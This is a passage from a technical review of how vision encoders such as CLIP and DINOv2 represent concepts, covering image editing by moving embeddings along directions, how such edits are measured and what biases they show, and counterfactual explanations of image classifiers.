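If ordinary photos work the same way, a family photo's score along an age direction combines the scores of everyone in it. A step along that direction also doesn't specify whether to make the grandmother or the baby look older.

Koishigarina and colleagues' probes could distinguish scenes such as a red square with a blue triangle and a blue square with a red triangle. If each object's vector were only the sum of its colour and shape vectors, these two scenes would have the same embedding, so the objects' vectors must contain something more. After the researchers subtracted the vectors for individual colours, shapes and other properties, probes could identify a single property only 5 per cent of the time, but whole objects 85 per cent of the time.

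This extra information seems to be specific to each object. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from lists of properties. For objects the networks had not seen, the predicted image embeddings usually contained the right properties, but identified the right objects at most 20 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained CLIP-style models from scratch on artificial scenes. The models that handled new objects well had embeddings that fitted a formula with products of property vectors as well as sums. A purely additive formula may therefore suit a portrait of one person better than a crowded scene.

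### Regions instead of directions

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose that a concept is a bounded region rather than a direction that continues indefinitely. They studied the vectors that DINOv2 produces for small patches of an image. In their proposal, each vector is a sum of mixtures:

x = Σ_g Σ_j α_gj a_gj, where every α_gj ≥ 0 and Σ_j α_gj = 1 for each group g

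The groups are kinds of property, such as animal, colour and texture. Within each group, the vectors a_gj are typical examples, or archetypes, and the weights α_gj measure how close the patch is to each one. For example, a patch might be mostly rabbit in the animal group and mostly brown in the colour group.

This structure resembles what the network computes. Each attention head, a component that gathers information from different patches, outputs a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, and the network then adds the outputs of its heads.

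Suppose face embeddings are mixtures of three archetypes: a child at (0, 0), an adult at (1, 1) and an elderly person at (2, 0). The direction (1, 0) orders them correctly by age, with scores of 0, 1 and 2. But growing up moves an embedding along (1, 1), while growing old moves it along (1, −1), at right angles to the first step. No mixture scores above 2, so moving an embedding along (1, 0) past that score takes it outside the region that real faces occupy.

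Fel and colleagues' evidence for this view is suggestive but indirect. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on the patch vectors. The features pointed in more similar directions than they would if the network spread them out to avoid interference. The patches of a single image also formed a connected, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers removed position information. But they also found pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, as one would expect if some attributes run along a single axis. The results also concern patches in DINOv2, while an age direction in CLIP usually applies to the embedding of a whole image.

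Other evidence suggests that some concepts need more than one direction. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which DINOv2 represents handwritten digits by their closeness to central points, and others in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In the research on additive parts, ordered attributes typically needed at most four dimensions, and often no more than two.

Linear methods can still be useful even if mixtures describe embeddings better. The proposal keeps addition between groups, so age could still change a face and a hand in the same way. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (De Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) adopts the idea of mixtures and assumes that one linear map, with several output dimensions, can read all the values of an attribute such as colour. The researchers built such a map from a model that answers questions about images, using examples of only four colours.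 The map correctly named 51 per cent of colours not among the examples.

Photos of people at three ages could show whether a single direction is enough to represent age. If it is, the average change in embedding from age 20 to 40 should point the same way as the change from 40 to 70, for both faces and hands. With mixtures of three or more archetypes, the two changes could point in different directions even within one regime.

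## Editing an image by moving its embedding

Moving a face's embedding along an age direction gives another list of numbers. To see the older face, we need a decoder, a generative model that turns an embedding into an image. A decoder can't simply reverse the encoder, because many different pictures have almost the same embedding. It has to supply the details that the embedding doesn't specify, and the edit will look like the same photo only if those details match the original.

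### From adult lion to cub

unCLIP, the system that Ramesh and colleagues built in 2022, uses a diffusion model as its decoder. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image is left. unCLIP's decoder also receives a CLIP image embedding, and it learns to produce pictures that match it. The decoder makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which two more networks enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024.

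Diffusion models often add randomness at every step. A sampling method called DDIM can work without it, so the same starting noise and embedding always produce the same picture. This also lets a user run the steps backwards to find the starting noise that reproduces a given photo, a process called DDIM inversion.

Making the lion younger takes five steps:

1. Encode the photo with CLIP to get its embedding, z.
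2. Run DDIM inversion on the photo, with z as the decoder's other input, to recover the starting noise.
3. Compute the text-difference direction, d, from a caption about an adult lion to one about a lion cub.
4. Rotate z part of the way towards d.
5. Decode the rotated embedding, using the noise from step 2.

If Ω is the angle between z and d, and θ is the fraction of that angle to cover, the rotated embedding is

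z_θ = [sin((1 − θ)Ω) z + sin(θΩ) d] / sin Ω

Ramesh and colleagues increase θ gradually from 0 to a maximum that is usually between 0.25 and 0.50. If z and d are at right angles, a θ of 0.25 turns the embedding by 22.5 degrees. Adding about 0.41 times d to z and scaling the result back to length one gives the same vector. Rotation therefore follows the same path as adding a multiple of d and rescaling, but equal increases in θ turn the embedding by equal angles.

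The embedding holds what CLIP encodes about the photo, such as its subject (a lion), the lion's apparent age and the style of the picture. The noise holds the rest of what the decoder needs to reproduce the photo, such as exact shapes and positions. For a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, the noise has 12,288 numbers, compared with 1,024 in the embedding.

Ramesh and colleagues examined what the embedding holds by keeping it fixed and adding randomness to the decoding. Variations of a surrealist painting still contained a clock and still looked surreal, but less essential details changed. They also decoded embeddings rebuilt from only some of their principal components. One picture showed food and perhaps a container when rebuilt from a few components, and tomatoes and a bottle when rebuilt from more.

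The two codes don't separate the photo's content perfectly. The recovered noise reproduces the photo only when combined with the original embedding, so the background may change when the embedding moves. Ramesh and colleagues show four edits, including one that makes a Victorian house modern and one that changes a winter landscape to autumn. Their human raters judged only pictures generated from captions, so the ratings don't measure how often an edit succeeds.

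### Moving inside a face generator instead

An older group of methods makes the edit inside StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network especially good at faces, and uses CLIP only as a guide. *Discovering and Mitigating Biases in CLIP-based Image Editing*, by Tanjim, Singh and colleagues, describes one of these methods, StyleCLIP. StyleGAN controls each picture with a long list of numbers, called channels. StyleCLIP nudges one channel up and down in about 100 generated faces and measures how each nudge changes the picture's CLIP embedding. The channel's relevance to an edit is the average dot product of these changes with the desired direction in CLIP's space. To make a face older, StyleCLIP changes the channels most relevant to age.

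*CLIP2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) finds directions without choosing attributes in advance. It runs principal component analysis on the CLIP embeddings of 70,000 face photos or 100,000 generated faces. For each component, it takes the 100 highest-scoring faces and searches for words whose text embeddings match their average embedding. If the words have unrelated meanings, as when a component combines age with facial expression, it replaces the component with a separate direction for each meaning. It then transfers the named directions to StyleGAN's latent space.

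Other methods adjust StyleGAN's latent code until the CLIP embedding of the generated image is as close as possible to a target. The simplest target is the caption's embedding, but the modality gap prevents any face image's embedding from getting very close to it. Zhou and colleagues therefore build a target from the photo's own embedding. To make a face look happy, for example, they find the part of the photo's embedding that lies in the subspace spanned by the embeddings of captions for six basic emotions. They weaken that part, add the corresponding part of the embedding of the caption "happy", and leave the rest unchanged.

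They tested this on 5,880 images, using a separate network to check the results. For StyleCLIP, the choice of target made a large difference:

| Target for the edit | Identity loss (lower is better) | Other attributes unchanged (%) | Requested attribute present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption embedding | 0.198 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| Photo embedding with one part changed | 0.134 | 28.9 | 52.9 |
| Text-difference direction | 0.116 | 30.6 | 20.6 |

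The text-difference direction preserved the most, partly because it changed so little. Even with Zhou and colleagues' target, the checking network's classification of some other attribute, such as age or race, changed in about 71 per cent of images.

The methods differ in where the direction comes from and which vector moves:

| Method | Source of the direction or target | What moves |
|---|---|---|
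| unCLIP | Captions in CLIP's space | The CLIP embedding |
| StyleCLIP, with relevance scores | Captions in CLIP's space | StyleGAN's channels |
| Abdal and colleagues | Principal components in CLIP's space | StyleGAN's latent code |
| Zhou and colleagues | The photo and captions in CLIP's space | StyleGAN's latent code |

If StyleCLIP makes a face convincingly older, this shows that StyleGAN's channels can age a face and that CLIP can help find the right ones, but not that a straight step in CLIP's own space would have had the same effect. StyleGAN can only produce the type of picture it was trained on, so a face generator can't edit a picture of a lion.

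### Swapping one part of an embedding

Instead of moving along a direction by a chosen amount, one can copy part of another photo's embedding. Dorfman, Cohen-Bar and colleagues (2025), in *IP-Composer*, do this with an image adapter, an add-on that lets an existing text-to-image model take a CLIP image embedding as input. To copy an outfit from one photo to another, they ask a language model for about 150 descriptions of outfits, run these through CLIP's text encoder, and find the main directions that the results span. If P is the projection onto those directions, the new embedding is

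x_new = x_ref − P x_ref + P x_outfit

Here x_ref is the embedding of the photo to be edited, and x_outfit is the embedding of the photo with the desired outfit. Dorfman and colleagues used 30 directions for outfits and 120 for more varied attributes, such as patterns.

With a single direction d, the formula reduces to

x_new = x_ref + (d·x_other − d·x_ref) d

This moves the embedding along d until its projection score equals the other photo's. With an age direction, a user could make one person look as old as another without guessing the step size.

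In a user study, 35 people made 560 choices and generally preferred these pictures to those from three other methods. The researchers also tried finding the directions from generated images of outfits instead of descriptions. This copied more unwanted content, because the backgrounds of those images varied along with the outfits.

A subspace sometimes holds less than its name suggests. One based on descriptions of types of outfit, such as "dress" and "tuxedo", didn't transfer the colour until the descriptions also mentioned colours. Combinations can also have unexpected results. Putting a leopard's pattern on a zebra's body tended to produce animals with a giraffe's head, although neither photo contained a giraffe.

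### Colour changes that no single direction can make

unCLIP and the image adapter use one embedding for the whole picture. An encoder's last layer also has a vector for each small patch, and these vectors keep far more detail. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained a network on 115,000 photos to rebuild each picture from the patch vectors of SigLIP or SigLIP 2. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the patch vectors contain 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the picture itself.

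They then looked for a change to the patch vectors that would swap red and blue. Using 1,024 photos and copies with the two colour channels swapped, they fitted a single matrix Q to map each original patch vector to its swapped counterpart. They required Q to preserve vector lengths and, like a colour swap, to restore the original when applied twice. When they applied Q to the patch vectors of new photos, the rebuilt pictures looked almost the same as those rebuilt from photos with swapped colours.

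A matrix with these properties leaves some directions unchanged and reverses others, so it can turn a red patch blue and a blue patch red at the same time. Adding the same vector to every patch couldn't do this, because the two patches have to move in opposite directions. The encoder can therefore represent a change linearly even if no single direction describes it.

Another matrix could add plausible colours to black-and-white photos. It worked well for skin, grass, trees and sky, whose colours are fairly predictable. Turning grass green requires knowing what colour grass usually is, so the result suggests that the patch vectors encode some of that knowledge linearly.

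Reconstructed images were closer to the originals with SigLIP 2 than with SigLIP at all four resolutions tested. Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute this to SigLIP 2's additional training tasks, though the two models were also trained on different selections of captions.

### Changing one sparse-autoencoder feature

A sparse autoencoder provides a ready-made set of directions for editing. Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, trained one on the CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million images and used Kandinsky 2.2, an open diffusion model, to turn embeddings back into images. To edit an image, Daujotas changes the activation of one feature, rebuilds the embedding, and adds back the part of the original embedding that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Without this last step, the images lost some quality.

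Adding back the error also makes the edit very simple. Let x be the original embedding, x̂ its reconstruction, and x̂′ the reconstruction after a feature's activation changes from f to f′. If d is the feature's writing direction, then

x̂′ + (x − x̂) = x + (f′ − f)d

The result is an ordinary step along d. The autoencoder supplies the direction and a scale for the step, but its reconstruction errors don't affect the rest of the picture.

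Daujotas applied 200 randomly chosen features to a standard template image, and a human rater judged that 88 per cent of the results clearly showed the intended change. This is strong evidence that many features can produce the changes they are named for, but weaker evidence about subtle edits to real photos, because the activations were 7.5 times the highest found in the data.

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) found that activating a feature with a clear name often has little effect on the model's output. They used an autoencoder with 65,536 features inside a CLIP encoder that encodes images for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Only about 19 per cent of the features scored above average both for matching a named concept and for making LLaVA name that concept when activated.

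Their concept-bottleneck autoencoder removes the lowest-scoring features and adds new ones trained to match concepts the user lists. They report average gains of 32.1 per cent in interpretability and 14.5 per cent in steerability across three models, though the scores they list imply about 12 per cent for steerability. For images made with an unCLIP decoder, steerability rose by only 2.1 per cent, with scores going from 0.642 to 0.659 in one test and from 0.654 to 0.664 in another.

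The image tests started from a blank white picture or with every other feature set to zero, so they measure whether a feature can produce a concept from almost nothing, not whether it can change part of a photo without altering the rest.

### Measuring an edit

A good edit makes the requested change and leaves everything else as it was, and researchers usually measure these separately. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, describe the common measures in a survey of the field. One of the most widely used for the requested change is CLIP directional similarity:

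S = Δx·Δt / (‖Δx‖ ‖Δt‖)

Δx is the change in the image's CLIP embedding, and Δt is the difference between the embeddings of a caption for the edited image and one for the original. Comparing Δx with Δt is a nearly circular test of an unCLIP edit, because the method moves the embedding towards Δt. If the Δt for old age also encodes glasses, an edit that adds glasses could improve the score. A classifier built without CLIP gives a more independent check.

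Researchers measure how much of the photo survives by comparing the two pictures' pixels, their DINO embeddings, or their internal vectors in an image-recognition network (LPIPS). For faces, identity loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the two pictures' embeddings in a face-recognition network. An editor that returned every photo unchanged would score perfectly on all of these measures, and a large edit that does exactly what the user asked can score badly. Zang and colleagues add that such measures often disagree with human judgements and can't reliably show whether an edit produced, say, three balloons instead of two.

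Identity is especially hard to measure when the edit changes age. A face changes shape between childhood and old age, so even a correct edit makes it less similar to the original. A method that minimises identity loss may preserve the person partly by ageing them too little.

### When a prompt changes more than it mentions

An edit can also change attributes that the user never mentioned. Tanjim and colleagues gave StyleCLIP prompts for 14 occupations, such as "Face of a carpenter", and found that it added a goatee to a woman's face. The prompt for a writer made a young person look older, and the one for a software engineer lightened a person's skin.

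They measured these changes by comparing a separate classifier's scores before and after each edit, using 40 images per occupation. For StyleCLIP's face edits, the average shift was 0.30 for sex, 0.14 for age and 0.11 for race, where zero means no change.

One of their remedies removes the gender and race components from the caption's embedding, the same projection Shen and colleagues used on their age direction. This reduced the shift for sex to 0.24 but had almost no effect on the shift for race. Another remedy adjusts the generator's code for the edited picture to restore the person's identity while still matching the caption. It reduced the shift for sex to 0.18 and for age to 0.10, but the pictures also looked less like the requested occupation, and their score from an occupation classifier fell from 0.20 to 0.16.

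Unwanted changes can come from the generator as well as from CLIP. Zhou and colleagues found that every method they tried could easily make men bald but had great difficulty doing the same to women. They point out that both StyleGAN and CLIP learned from photos in which bald women are rare. Since either model could cause a biased edit, showing that CLIP's direction is biased would also require comparing the direction with embeddings of real photos or trying it with another decoder.

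### Embeddings that no photo has

A decoder is trained on the embeddings of real photos, and a long step can take an embedding far from all of them. If z and d are at right angles, a θ of 0.50 gives a cosine of 0.71 between the edited and original embeddings. That puts them further apart than the embeddings of the dog and cat photos that Zhou and colleagues compared. The comparison is rough because unCLIP uses a different CLIP model, but it shows that these steps aren't small.

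A decoder can tolerate embeddings that differ somewhat from those of real images. Ramesh and colleagues gave their decoder caption embeddings in place of image embeddings, and the pictures were reasonable despite the modality gap. They were worse, though, than when another network first converted each caption into an image embedding. The FID score was 16.55 without that network and 7.99 with it. FID measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real ones, so lower is better.

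Larger steps can fail more visibly. Kulkarni and colleagues often got noisy pictures when they activated ordinary autoencoder features. A reader who tried Daujotas's online tool noticed that strong edits quickly made the model fail. Allakhverdov and colleagues warn that their network may give implausible results for patch vectors unlike those in its training data.

Training pushes the decoder towards realistic pictures whatever the input, so a realistic picture doesn't prove that the edited embedding was realistic. Encoding the edited picture is a useful check. If its embedding is far from the one the decoder received, the decoder has left out or replaced part of the requested change.

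### Detail that gets lost

Moving an embedding along a direction can't change anything the embedding doesn't contain, and the decoder has to invent any detail missing from its input. Dorfman and colleagues say their image adapter can't capture a person's exact identity. With unCLIP, the recovered noise can supply the missing detail, but only while the embedding stays close to the original.

Sometimes it is hard to tell whether the encoder or the decoder lost the information. When Ramesh and colleagues encoded and decoded pictures of two objects, the objects often exchanged colours. They suggest that CLIP's embedding doesn't explicitly record which colour belongs to which object. But Koishigarina and colleagues found that linear probes can read this from CLIP's image embeddings. The two studies used different images and models, so both could be right, or the decoder may have failed to use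 information that the embedding held. An embedding can therefore contain more information than the decoded picture shows.

### Instruction-following editors

In 2026, someone who just wants to make the person in a portrait look older would probably use an editor that follows written instructions. Such editors learn from many examples, each with an original picture, an instruction and an edited picture. InstructPix2Pix, an early one, learned from more than 450,000 generated examples. It takes instructions through CLIP's text encoder. Tanjim and colleagues found that it also changed people's apparent sex when given an occupation, with an average shift of 0.35.

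Zang and colleagues had 12 experts rate ten open models, the newest from November 2025, on 1,353 pairs of images and instructions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the best scores were 3.98 for changing an object's attributes, such as colour or material, and 3.69 for retouching portraits. More recent models may do better. None of the ten edits an image by moving its CLIP embedding along a direction, so the ratings aren't a direct comparison with that method. But instruction-following editors can also move objects, change text and carry out several instructions in sequence, which are all difficult to express as a step along one direction.

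Direction-based editing still has some advantages. A user can vary the strength of an edit continuously, copy the edit from a reference photo, or use a direction that has no name. Because the change to the embedding is known, the edited image can also help show what the direction represents.

Instruction-following editors could also help test directions. An editor could make the person in each of hundreds of portraits look older, and CLIP could encode each portrait before and after the edit. Sonthalia and colleagues had to compare photos of different people when they tested whether age has a consistent direction. Edited pairs would remove most of the other differences between the photos. The main source of error would then be unrequested changes that the editor tends to make, such as adding glasses to older faces.

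## Explaining a classifier with edits along directions

When a classifier labels a portrait "old", we can ask which change to the picture would have changed the label. If darkening the hair changes it to "young" but removing the glasses doesn't, the classifier probably responds to hair colour. We can answer this kind of question with an edited picture, called a counterfactual image. One way to make such an image is to move an embedding along an attribute's direction.

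Heatmaps, a more common type of explanation, highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the decision most. As *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out, a heatmap can't show that size or colour matters, or how the highlighted part would have to change. A counterfactual image can show these things if people can see the change. However, neural networks can also give a different label to a picture whose pixels have changed too little for people to notice. Such pictures, called adversarial examples, reveal nothing about hair or glasses, so a method for making counterfactual images has to avoid them.

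### A linear head or a separate network

Some classifiers, such as linear probes, consist of a frozen encoder and a linear head that computes the score w·z + b from the embedding z. A step of length t along a unit direction v changes this score by t(w·v) for every picture. If v is the age direction, the head's sensitivity to it is w·v, which we can calculate without making any pictures. An edited picture shows what a step along the direction looks like.

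Other classifiers are separate networks trained on pixels instead of CLIP embeddings. A step in CLIP's space can affect such a network only after a decoder turns the new embedding into an image. To choose the step, researchers first train a linear probe on CLIP embeddings to imitate the network's decisions, which is a form of distillation. They use the probe's weights to calculate the edit, then run the original network on the edited image.

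The probe can match the network's decisions while relying on different features. Suppose 98 per cent of the photos show either blond women or men with other hair colours. A probe that uses only gender would then agree with a network that uses only hair colour on 98 per cent of the photos. They would differ only on the remaining 2 per cent, which show blond men or women with other hair colours, so the probe needs plenty of photos like these.

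### How DiDAE makes an edit

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) describes DiDAE, a method for both kinds of classifier. Like unCLIP, DiDAE encodes a photo with a frozen encoder and recovers the decoder's starting noise by DDIM inversion. It then rewrites the embedding z as a list of coefficients, one for each direction vₖ in a dictionary, moves z along one of these directions, and decodes the result with the recovered noise.

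Repeating the last two steps for other directions gives counterfactual images of the same photo, each with a different attribute changed. Only the decoder needs training.

If the photos have attribute labels, Bender and Morik find the dictionary by orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Let each row of a matrix Z be a photo's embedding and each row of S its labels. The method looks for directions at right angles to one another, the columns of Ω, that make ZΩ as close as possible to S. It uses a singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation:

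SᵀZ = UDVᵀ, and then Ω = VUᵀ

Each row of SᵀZ is a sum of embeddings weighted by one attribute's labels. If the data are centred and the attribute is binary, the row points in the same direction as the difference between the mean embeddings of images with and without the attribute. The formula replaces these rows with the set of mutually perpendicular directions that fits them best overall.

This can correct for attributes that tend to occur together in the data. In the earlier age and grey hair example, the vectors along (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) become exactly (1, 0) and (0, 1). But this works only because ageing and greying move the embedding in perpendicular directions. If two attributes vary independently but move embeddings along directions 60 degrees apart, the alignment turns each direction 15 degrees away from the other. An edit that adds one unit of age then removes about 0.27 units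 of the other attribute.

When there are no labels, Bender and Morik apply the singular value decomposition to Z itself, which amounts to principal component analysis if the embeddings are centred. They tested this on synthetic pictures of a small square on a plain background. One component controlled the square's brightness and another the background's, but two others each mixed horizontal and vertical position. They point out that many pairs of perpendicular axes describe position equally well, so the data provide no basis for selecting the pair that people would choose.

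DiDAE has two ways of choosing how far to move. The first, reflection, changes a coefficient cₖ to −cₖ, which is a step of −2cₖ along vₖ. It needs no classifier, and Bender and Morik use it to see what each direction represents. Reflection treats zero as the midpoint between having an attribute and lacking it, which isn't always right. For example, if all portraits have coefficients between 0.1 and 0.3, reflection produces values that no portrait has.

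### The step that reverses a decision

Boundary inversion, the other way, calculates the step from the classifier's weights. Bender and Morik leave out the offset b, so the decision changes where w·z = 0. We want a step of length t along v that gives the opposite score:

w·(z + tv) = −w·z

Expanding the left side gives w·z + t(w·v) = −w·z, and therefore

t = −2(w·z) / (w·v)

Suppose w·z = 0.2. If w·v = 0.8, the classifier responds strongly to the attribute and the step is −0.5. If w·v = 0.05, the step is −8.

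If z has length one and is at right angles to v, the step of −0.5 turns the embedding by about 27 degrees, which is within the range that Ramesh and colleagues used for their edits with unCLIP. A decoder may well produce a recognisable version of the same person. The step of −8 turns the embedding by 83 degrees and makes it eight times as long. Almost nothing of the original embedding is left, and no real photo has an embedding near the new one. The decoder might return noise or a different person, and neither would show how the attribute affects the classifier.

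A step of −8 is still informative, because it shows that no realistic change in this attribute would reverse the decision on its own. The formula gives a step that reverses the decision for every direction unless w·v is exactly zero, so a reversal alone isn't evidence that an attribute matters. That depends on the step's length relative to how much real photos vary along v. A step of 0.5 is modest if the photos' scores span a range of 1, but far too long if they span 0.05.

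The factor of 2 also makes the edit larger than necessary, since a step just over half as long would cross the boundary and change the decision. The full step goes as far past the boundary as the photo was from it, which makes the classifier as confident in the new label as it was in the old one. Photos that the classifier labelled more confidently therefore get larger edits.

### Tests with a planted shortcut

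Bender and Morik tested whether the edits expose a shortcut by training classifiers on data in which a spurious attribute matched the label 98 per cent of the time. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, using a training set altered so that nearly all the people without blond hair were men. The other was to judge the brightness of the small square, with the brightness of the background as the spurious attribute. Each test set had 1,000 pictures, balanced so that the shortcut no longer worked.

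DiDAE was compared with three gradient-based methods, DiME, ACE and FastDiME. These methods repeatedly calculate how the classifier's score would respond to small changes in the image and adjust the image accordingly, while a diffusion model keeps it realistic. The comparison for separate networks also includes SCE, an earlier method from Bender and others' *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025). SCE also uses gradients, but takes them from a retrained copy of the classifier whose score changes more smoothly.

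These are the percentages of edits that counted as valid flips:

| Classifier | DiME | ACE | FastDiME | SCE | DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, linear head on OpenCLIP | 10.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | – | 49.0 |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 20.0 | 26.5 | 12.0 | 92.0 | 42.0 |
| Squares, linear head | 6.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | – | 22.5 |
| Squares, ResNet-18 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 36.0 | 17.5 |

OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and ResNet-18 is a small convolutional network trained from scratch. SCE has no score for the linear heads because its copying step requires retraining a network from random weights. The DiDAE scores for squares come from the dictionary based on labels. Without labels, the score was the same for the ResNet but fell to 10.0 for the linear head.

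DiDAE was clearly the best of the methods that could run on classifiers built on an encoder. But for the ResNet trained on faces, SCE produced more than twice as many valid flips as DiDAE. Bender and Morik suggest that DDIM inversion loses detail and that some edited embeddings end up where the decoder is unreliable. They also note that SCE rarely finds more than two different counterfactuals for a photo, because it blocks regions it has already changed. DiDAE can produce one for every direction in its dictionary, even if two attributes affect the same part of the face.

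DiDAE's largest advantage is speed. On one A100 GPU, it made about 12 face edits a second, compared with 1.25 for FastDiME and 0.02 for SCE. A thousand edits would take under a minute and a half with DiDAE and about 14 hours with SCE.

The squares were in one respect an easier test than any natural dataset. Bender and Morik trained the encoder for that task to predict the position and brightness values they had used to generate each picture, so its embeddings already separated the relevant attributes. CLIP, the encoder used for faces, was not trained to predict facial attributes in this way.

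### What counts as a valid flip

An edit counts as valid if it changes the decisions of both the classifier and a second network, the "oracle", which Bender and Morik train from scratch to imitate the classifier. Adversarial noise often depends on the exact weights of one network, so it is less likely to change the decision of another network with different weights.

This is a reasonable filter for noise, but the oracle learns the classifier's biases along with its decisions. If the classifier uses gender to predict hair colour, the oracle probably does too. An edit that turns a blond woman into a blond man could then change both decisions and count as valid, although the hair is as blond as before. That edit would help explain the classifier by revealing its reliance on gender, but the score can't show whether an edit changed only the attribute that its direction is meant to represent. An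 edit that changed gender, hair colour and make-up together would score just as well. Bender and Morik's results include no human ratings of the edits and no measure of how much other attributes changed.

Boundary inversion changes each photo's embedding so that the linear head's score is reversed, but only 49 per cent of the finished edits were valid. In the other cases, either the decoded picture no longer had the intended embedding or the oracle disagreed with the classifier. The 49 per cent figure does not separate these two kinds of failure.

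Studies that count every changed decision report much higher rates. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, list a flip rate of 95 per cent for ACE on both smiling and age, while ACE's rate of valid flips for blond hair was 26.5 per cent with the ResNet. The tasks and classifiers differ, but part of the gap probably comes from flips that wouldn't change a second network's decision. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design* found a related effect within SCE, which became much more prone to adversarial changes without the step that keeps its pictures close to real ones.

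### Attributes chosen in words

DiDAE needs either labelled photos or a person to interpret its components. With CLIP's text encoder, a user can instead list the attributes to test. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the embedding of "a face" from that of, for example, "a face with eyeglasses", and uses StyleCLIP's relevance scores to convert the difference into a change in StyleGAN's channels. It then searches for the strength of each edit that changes the classifier's output as much as possible.

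Without a further constraint, the search could change an age classifier's prediction simply by ageing the face. Luo and colleagues therefore penalise edits that change CLIP's own prediction of the attribute being classified. This leaves edits that change the classifier's output when they shouldn't. For example, their age classifier was more likely to label a face as older when the edit shortened the hair or made the person look less joyful.

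To check the method against a known answer, Luo and colleagues trained an age classifier to rely on a fringe (hair over the forehead). The training set had 10,000 young people with a fringe, 10,000 older people without one, and only 100 people in each of the other two combinations. The method correctly ranked the fringe as the most influential attribute. So did a comparison that used AttGAN, a face editor trained on 15 labelled attributes, but it found less sensitivity to the other attributes. Luo and colleagues think this is because AttGAN's labelled training separates attributes better. Some of the weaker influences in their own results may therefore come from edits that also altered the fringe.

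The result also depends on which attributes the user lists, so a classifier that seems stable with one list may be easy to change with another. With five attributes, including pale skin and a pointy nose, the search changed an ordinary age classifier's decision for 62 per cent of faces. Adding beard, smiling and lipstick to the list raised this to 91 per cent.

*Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) also uses text-difference directions, but its method, CounTEX, produces a list of weighted concepts instead of a picture. CounTEX adds a weighted sum of the directions to the embedding and adjusts the weights until the classifier's decision changes, with a penalty to keep most weights small. In one example, a linear head on CLIP mistook a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros. The largest positive weight was on "water" and the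 largest negative one on "field", which fits the training photos, where rhinos usually stood in fields and hippos were often in water. When the researchers used unCLIP to put water behind the animal, the classifier gave the right answer.

For separate networks, CounTEX doesn't replace the classifier with a linear probe. It trains one small network to translate the classifier's internal vectors into CLIP embeddings and another to translate them back. The explanation then runs as follows:

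score = f_top(g_back(g_to(f_bottom(x)) + Σₖ wₖvₖ))

Here f_bottom and f_top are the lower and upper parts of the classifier, and the g functions are the two translators. The final decision still comes from the classifier's own upper layers, which is an advantage over a probe. However, the translators' error was 0.21 to 0.33 on a scale where two different pictures of the same class were typically 0.68 to 0.77 apart, so each translation noticeably shifts the embedding before any edit is made.

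Kim, Oh and colleagues measured CounTEX's accuracy by comparing its weights with lists of the attributes that distinguish one animal from another. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, CounTEX scored 0.81 for the linear head on CLIP, compared with 0.64 for an older method based on collections of example images. But the lists describe the animals rather than what the classifier relies on, so a correct explanation of a classifier that recognises hippos by the water would score poorly.

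*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) tested CounTEX on classifiers that judge whether a photo is private. CounTEX changed many concepts at once, which moved the embedding further from the original than a method that changed only a few did. A long list of small weights also makes it hard to say simply which concepts mattered.

### Attributes learned with the classifier

CLIP's embedding might not capture a faint mark on a medical scan that decides the diagnosis, and then no direction in CLIP's space could explain the decision. *Explaining in Style* avoids this problem by training a new generator for each classifier. Its method, StylEx, gives StyleGAN the classifier's output as an extra input and penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for the original image and its reconstruction, so the generator has to preserve whatever the classifier responds to.

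StylEx then searches StyleGAN's channels for attributes that affect the classifier. It takes pictures that the classifier doesn't label as, say, "young", changes each channel up and down, and keeps the change that raises the average score for "young" the most. It then sets aside the pictures whose scores changed a lot and repeats the search on the rest, so that one dominant attribute doesn't hide others that matter in other pictures. The researchers applied StylEx to tasks involving age, animals, diseased leaves and retinal scans, among others.

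Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025), in *DiffEx*, follow much the same plan with a diffusion model. They train small networks to suggest directions, instead of changing single channels. Training rewards each direction for having a similar effect on all pictures and a different effect from the other directions. Because each network takes the picture's vector as input, the direction can vary between pictures. They found that a gender classifier responded to short hair and lipstick.

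They also applied DiffEx to microscope images of cells, where the relevant attributes may have no everyday names. The drug Nocodazole scatters the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside the cell. When DiffEx edited images of untreated cells so that the classifier would label them as treated, the Golgi apparatus became more scattered, and the reverse edit made it less scattered. The researchers confirmed the drug's effect on real images with separate measuring software. This is stronger support for the explanation than the face examples provide, because the edit reproduced a known biological effect.

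A competing method, Global Counterfactual Directions, changed the gender classifier's score more than DiffEx did, but it altered several attributes at once, while DiffEx mostly shortened the hair. So the edit that changes the score most is not always the most useful explanation.

StylEx and DiffEx both need a new generative model for each classifier. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2024) keep an existing text-to-image model and need access only to the classifier's predictions (*Text to Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*). They learn new text embeddings, in effect invented words, that stand for what the classifier treats as each class. To edit a photo, they recover its starting noise and regenerate the photo from that noise with the invented word for the other class. The invented words replace the linear probe as a way of imitating the classifier, but they cover everything that distinguishes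 the classes, so they don't isolate attributes such as hair colour or glasses.

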